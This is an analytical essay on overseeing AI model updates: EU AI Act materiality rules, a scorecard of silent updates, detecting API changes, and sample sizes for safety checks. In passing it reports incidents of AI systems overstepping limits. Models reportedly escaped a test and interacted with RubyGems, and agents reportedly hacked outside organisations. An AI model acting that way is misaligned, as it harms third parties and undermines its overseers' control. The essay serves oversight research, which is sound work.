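The developer decides whether a change is material, usually while preparing to release it. Companies' own safety policies have the same weakness, but under the Code the AI Office can question the decision. Signatories must keep track of their key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, and the Commission can test a model itself. However, the AI Office may not know there is a decision to question, because Measure 7.6 does not require a developer that considers an update immaterial to report that conclusion when it releases the update.

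Light benchmarks may also miss a change in behaviour. A new model could score no higher than its predecessor on virology questions but be much more willing to answer them. The condition on known differences is supposed to cover this, but a developer that never tested for a change in propensity could honestly say that it knew of none. Samwald and colleagues partly address this by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty and by including propensities in what model evaluations should assess. An explicit requirement to compare the new model's refusals and behaviour with the reference model's would be better and would take little extra work.

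The public sees much less than the AI Office does. A signatory has to publish a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information. A company could meet this duty with a document less detailed than the system cards that developers already publish voluntarily. Researchers may therefore lack the information to check whether an update was material.

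### The case for proportionality

The Code accepts these limits partly because full assessments are slow. It describes at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant 23 days after releasing it. If every update needed a full assessment, a developer working at that pace would have each new version ready before it had finished testing the previous one.

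Qualified outside evaluators are also scarce. The European Commission recognises that the field is still developing and that evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods. If evaluators spend a month confirming that a cheap model is weaker than last year's flagship, they have less time for the new flagship. The Code therefore matches scrutiny to risk and lets developers keep old results that are still appropriate.

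This is a good argument for fewer full assessments and external evaluations, but a weaker one for publishing nothing about an exempt model. The developer has already written its justification for the AI Office, so publishing a short version with the benchmark scores would take little extra time.

### Who has signed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). Meta refused to sign it (PPC Land, *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*).

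A company that hasn't signed the Code has the same duties under the Act but must show in another way that it meets them. The Commission suggests that the company compare its measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. It also warns that such companies may get more requests for information, including about changes to their models. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code and may reduce fines for those that do.

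### What enforcement has shown since August 2026

The Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

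Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. Cornelißen reports that the requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly those without informal contact with the office. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each provider that received a request. A unit that small can't examine every update, so it has to rely on companies to identify the important ones.

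Self-reporting has already failed at least once. Soares reports that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not submitted a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software package service. Under the Code, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Such an incident is also one of the listed grounds for updating a Model Report, so a regulator that doesn't know about the incident can't ask about the update.

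In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient and had sent formal requests to both.

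Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, which happened during internal tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they go on the market, but the Commission told Tech Policy Press that a provider's duties last from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired.

The lifecycle rule may settle part of this dispute. If a company tests a new version of a model that is already on sale, the Commission can argue that both are the same model and that the duties apply to the test. In the Hugging Face case, this argument is strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, if it was on the EU market at the time. For the unreleased models involved, the argument may depend on whether OpenAI built them from the same pre-training run as a released model.

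Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could answer the regulator by saying it had shut down the model in question and was using a different one. The rule could also help with this problem. If the replacement came from the same pre-training run, it would legally be the same model, and the provider's duties would continue.

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any fine or recall under these rules, or any decision on whether a particular update was material. Cornelißen reports that it had also declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

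## Silent updates: can outsiders tell which version was tested?

A system card describes the version of a model that the developer tested. Customers, researchers and regulators can rely on it only if they are dealing with that version or one that behaves the same way. Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it materially changes how a deployed system behaves and the developer doesn't publicly tie the change to a named version and date. In August 2026 they published a survey of how much outsiders can check.

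### The Silent Updates Scorecard

The scorecard has 29 questions on topics including version names, change logs, the retirement of old models and safety evaluations. It covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Four more questions cover seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which run models for customers. One person scored everything using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. When all the companies scored zero on a question, the team looked for counterexamples.

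The companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44%. OpenAI got the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8).

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| New safety evaluations for major releases | 6 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
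| Safety-relevant changes marked in the change log | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot that the company tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 of 9 |

Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but the results are hard to match to a product. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers snapshots with names like "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. Matching results to a chatbot is even harder, because none of the seven companies that run one discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot is using.

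Anthropic is the partial exception. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, it has given each model a fixed identifier, and the Claude Opus 4.7 system card states that Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But some dangerous-capability figures in that card are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means not every figure describes the model customers get.

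The zero in the last row is less damning than it looks, because Abraham and Bucknall describe the requirement in two ways. In their main text, they ask for proof that the served weights, system prompt and filters match the tested ones. In their scoring notes, they ask only whether an outsider can connect the model in the API to a particular published evaluation. A developer could meet this second requirement by adding a line to its system card, and Anthropic arguably does so for Opus 4.7. Proving a match is much harder, because outsiders have only the developer's word that the model name an API returns is accurate.

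Replicate, a hosting service, comes closer to proving which version was tested. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from the files that changes if anything in them changes, and keeps old versions available. A researcher can note the hash during a test and request the same version later. The researcher still has to trust Replicate to run the files the hash identifies, but a company could no longer swap the model under an old label without lying.

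Hosting a model on several platforms also increases the number of versions in use. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock planned to keep offering it for another 143 days. By default, Microsoft's Azure adds content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI discloses whether and how it has quantized each model.

The audit checked the scorecard's evidence but didn't score the companies again, so nobody knows how closely a second rater would agree. The paper gives two different counts, three and four, for the companies that document changes in behaviour. Meta's API was open only to some users for part of the study, which limited what the rater could see. A zero means that the rater found no public evidence, and a company may keep better records in private. The 44% average is less useful than the separate rows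 because it combines measures as different as notice periods for old models and the identity of the tested snapshot.

### Aliases that move

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offered a model under the name "deepseek-chat" for about two years. Abraham and Bucknall count ten releases under that name from May 2024 to December 2025. A programmer who kept using the name throughout that period would have gone from DeepSeek-V2 to V3.2 without changing anything.

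DeepSeek has continued to update models without changing the names that programmers use. According to its *Change Log* (2026), "deepseek-v4-flash" got new post-training on 31 July 2026, with the same architecture and size. On 10 September DeepSeek retired that model and temporarily sent requests for it to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. DeepSeek reported scores on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test, of 76.7 for the July version and 88.1 for the replacement. Five weeks after the switch, it updated V4.1 Flash under the same name.

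DeepSeek announced each of these changes with a date and capability scores, so they weren't fully silent. But the entries contain no refusal rates or other results on safe behaviour. A customer could learn from the log that the model had become better at cybersecurity tasks, but not whether it had become more willing to help an attacker.

There is a reasonable case for aliases because they deliver fixes to customers who would otherwise never update, and some of those fixes improve safety. But only two of the nine companies publish a central list of the versions their aliases currently point to. Staying on a dated snapshot only partly avoids this problem, because the company can still change the filters or other software around the model.

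### Whether outsiders may test for themselves

If the documents don't show which version is running, an outsider can test the model directly, but the company's terms of service may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking. Cohere prohibits benchmarking outright. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses against building competing products, which they could plausibly use against someone who publishes test results.

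Counting those five is a cautious reading, since independent researchers do publish tests of OpenAI's models. But the risk is real, because in July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause of this kind, and press reports named benchmarking among the concerns. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by auditors and academics. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company.

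### Comparing answers to fixed prompts

The basic way to detect a silent update is to send the same prompts on two dates and compare the answers. Because a model may answer the same question differently each time, the tester has to work out whether the answers differ more than they would by chance.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and much-quoted study, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved. Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

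*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, from AI as Normal Technology, raised the main objection, which was that the study had measured a change in behaviour and readers had mistaken it for a loss of ability. In the early version of the study, all 500 numbers were prime. The critics tried 500 composite numbers and found that neither version of GPT-4 was really checking whether a number was prime. The March version nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". The coding test had a similar flaw. It measured whether an answer would run exactly as pasted, so a model that added a helpful explanation failed.

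The 84% and 51% come from a later, expanded version of the study by Chen and colleagues. If half the numbers were composite, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%, so the critics' account fits the June figure well but the March figure less well. The critics are right that a lopsided set of fixed prompts can make a change in behaviour look like a collapse in ability. But as they also pointed out, such a change can still break a product built on the model.

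*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a more recent comparison that directly concerns safety. It tested GPT-5 through the API in early October 2025 and compared the results with another benchmark's from mid-August. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and by October that ratio had about reversed. GPT-4o scored much the same both times, which makes it less likely that a difference in the test caused the reversal. On 3 October, OpenAI had updated how GPT-5 handled distress in ChatGPT, but the tests used the API, so outsiders cannot tell whether that update was the cause.

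### A detector built on near-ties

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes using only the first word of each answer, which avoids the expense of long conversations.

A language model gives every possible next word a score. At the lowest randomness setting it picks the word with the highest score, so most prompts produce the same first word every time. For a few prompts, two words are almost exactly tied, and small rounding differences on the server decide which one wins. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie. The method uses these prompts as follows:

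1. Send a large number of very short prompts, three times each, and keep those that produce more than one first word.
2. Choose five of them and ask each 50 times, to record how often each word appears.
3. Later, ask each of the five prompts three more times.
4. Measure how far the new frequencies are from the old ones, and average the result over the five prompts.

Suppose one prompt originally produced "Yes" 25 times and "The" 25 times, and the three new answers are all "Yes". The distance is half the sum of the differences:

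½ × (|0.5 − 1| + |0.5 − 0|) = 0.5

An unchanged model would give three identical answers to such a prompt a quarter of the time, so a single reading is weak evidence. In their live trial, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more.

They tested the method on small open models that they had deliberately altered, and it did well even when the alteration was a single step of fine-tuning. They then checked 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, showing that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with seven billion parameters to an entirely different one with 14 billion. Checking every hour would have cost about 52 cents per service per year.

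This is cheap enough for a university or a regulator to run permanently, but the researchers chose inexpensive services, and they found no usable prompts for about a fifth of those they searched. The method also failed on two services that hid the model's reasoning, because the first word wasn't visible. More fundamentally, it only detects changes after monitoring begins, so it can't show that the model was the tested version on the first day. It also flags any change, including harmless hardware changes. An alarm is a good reason to run a safety test, which needs many more prompts.

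### How many prompts a safety check needs

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of a set of prompts, and an update raises this to 4%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of prompts needed for each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates before and after, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate, and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. For 2% and 4%, this gives:

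n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0384) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 1,140

Rarer failures need far more.

| Failure rate before and after | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 0.4% and 0.9% | 4,050 |
| 1 and 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

The failure rate doubles in both the first and last rows. In each case the tester has to see about 23 failures from the old version and 46 from the new one, and finding that many takes a lot of prompts if failures are rare.

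A quick check of 300 prompts would therefore miss the rise from 2% to 4% about 70% of the time. A check of 1,000 prompts would most likely find no failures in the last row, before or after the update. Even if the model passes all 1,000 prompts, its true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 1,000, which could be a serious problem for a product with hundreds of millions of users. So a clean result from a short test can rule out little more than a large rise in a common failure.

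In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) uses the 0.4% and 0.9% example to ask whether reported changes of this size are real. Kaplan first measures how much two samples from the same unchanged model differ by chance, then compares two versions. With 35 standard harmful requests, the smallest change the method could reliably detect was between 11 and 23 percentage points. An update could therefore cut a model's refusal rate by ten points and still pass a test of that size. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many requests.

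Rewording the same questions is a poor way to enlarge the test. Asking 190 questions in six wordings each produces 1,140 prompts, but answers to the same question tend to be correlated, so they carry less information than answers to 1,140 separate questions would. Giving both versions of the model the same prompts and comparing their answers in pairs is a better way to save effort.

For rare failures, the grader can be a bigger obstacle than the number of prompts. Suppose an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. If the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, false flags outnumber real failures by ten to one. Even if the grader catches every real failure, the tester needs about 1.8 million prompts per version to detect a doubling of the failure rate. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would be very good. When Kaplan had an AI grader score the same 600 replies twice, the grader changed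 its label on 1.5% of them.

Testers can reduce these numbers by using deliberately hard prompts, which produce more failures. This gives a useful comparison between versions but doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use. After the release, a developer can find that out by looking at real conversations, which outsiders don't have.

Test results can also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful. Kaplan then asked the model questions about gaining resources or influence for itself, and compared it with a copy trained only on correct advice. The two were indistinguishable with reasoning on, but with reasoning off, the model trained on harmful advice gave the desired answer 30 percentage points less often. Kaplan induced this drift on purpose in a small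 model, so the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary updates cause similar drift. But companies do shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and a test of the default setting could miss how the model then behaves for their customers.

Businesses that build on someone else's model can run such tests too. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that they check each update against their own safety and performance standards and block any that fail. This works only if the business can stay on the old version while it tests. If its product uses a moving alias, customers will already be using the update by the time the business finds out that it failed.

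### Three triggers and the duties they bring

Abraham and Bucknall want rules for updates to replace phrases like "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift in benchmark scores beyond a set limit, a significant change in refusals, or a new dangerous capability | A full re-evaluation |
| Drift | A shift beyond a set limit in the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | An update to the documentation |
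| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, routing, tools, search functions or computing time | An entry in a log within a fixed period |

This arrangement has the advantage of requiring little after a small change, such as a rewritten prompt. The component trigger would cover the kind of change behind Grok's failures in 2025, which a rule about weights would miss. Despite its name, the capability trigger also applies when a model's refusals weaken, even if the model has gained no new abilities.

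Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations. They leave open the hardest decisions, which are what behaviours should count and how far each may move. Sample size restricts how small a drift limit can be, because a limit of one percentage point would be meaningless with a test set that can't detect changes smaller than 11 points. A regulator would have to specify the size of the test set along with the limit, or developers could avoid the trigger by testing too little to detect a change.

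Developers may also tune their models to a fixed test set. Rotating the questions helps, but the tester then has to run the previous version on each new set too, so that the results can be compared. An outsider can do this only while that version is still available. This is another reason to keep old snapshots online for a while after an update.

A third difficulty is volume, which Ferrario and Hatherley raise as a problem with update notices. A log partly avoids this because nobody has to read it unless something goes wrong. But a company that edits its prompts every week would still produce a long log, and the important entries would be easy to overlook.

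The Future Society's *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* suggests sorting updates by type instead. The Future Society examined 143 change-log entries from five developers, dated October 2023 to January 2025, and judged that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on safety. Its proposal would require a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that expand a model's capabilities, add features or bring it to new platforms. Minor improvements would need a simpler check or none, and developers would be encouraged to release safety updates.

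This is easier to apply, since a developer knows what kind of update it is making before it runs any tests. But the first category is so wide that it includes launching the Gemini app on iPhones. If every update that The Future Society considered potentially risky had needed a comprehensive assessment, each of the five developers would have had to do about one a month. The approach also relies on the developer's description of the update, which can be misleading. OpenAI presented the May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant as a change in style, but it changed several safety scores considerably, so triggers based on measured behaviour would have caught it.

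### Retesting only what an update affects

A full evaluation may not be necessary after every significant update. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, treats a safety case as a chain of separate claims, each with its own evidence. An update "reopens the links whose object, conditions, or assumptions it changes", and the developer or customer can keep the rest. The Blue Guide has a similar rule for modified products, but Reynolds explains in more detail how to decide what is still valid.

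In the worked example, which is invented, a Canadian law firm uses an AI system to draft research memos. The system consists of a language model, a legal database, a set of prompts and a lawyer who reviews every memo. The firm will accept a serious defect in at most 3% of finished memos. It tests the system on 200 old cases about whether a contract's termination clause is enforceable, and one finished memo has a serious defect. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below 2.35%, so the firm approves this use. It also tests the system on 200 cases about how much notice an employee should get. There, 18 memos have serious defects, so the firm does not approve that use.

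Suppose the supplier replaces the language model. The firm can reuse its definition of an eligible case, its lists of authorities each memo should cite, and its scoring rules. These took lawyers a long time to prepare, and they don't depend on the model. But the firm has to generate and score new memos, because its claim about defects was about the old model's output. If the supplier had changed only the reviewing instructions, the firm could have kept the old drafts and repeated only the review.

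The weak point is deciding which claims an update doesn't affect. A better model could make the firm's lawyers less effective at catching defects, even though the lawyers themselves haven't changed. In an example from Reynolds, reviewers catch 90% of the defects across several systems, but the figure is misleading because the weaker systems mostly invent citations, which are easy to spot, while the stronger ones mostly leave out an important case, which a reviewer may never notice. The firm would discover such a change only by repeating the part of the test that seemed unaffected.

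Anyone applying the argument has to know which component changed, whether the old configuration is still available for comparison, and which assumptions in the earlier evaluation depended on that component. Reynolds says that customers need notice of changes to the model, its safety filters, its search functions and the API. The log that Abraham and Bucknall propose would supply much of this information. It would help most with changes outside the weights, because it is fairly clear which tests to repeat when a search tool is added or a filter is loosened.

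The effects of new training are harder to confine, because training on one subject can alter a model's behaviour on others. When DeepSeek announced that it had only repeated the post-training of V4 Flash, customers learned that the architecture and size were the same, but not which answers had changed. After an update like that, every claim about the model's output needs to be tested again, although the test questions and scoring rules can be reused.

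Reynolds concludes that customers can justify only a narrower or conditional use if a supplier won't disclose what changed or let them keep a fixed version. The law firm might let the system suggest cases but not draft memos until it has repeated its tests. If the supplier updates the model faster than the firm can test it, the firm may have to give up the idea altogether.
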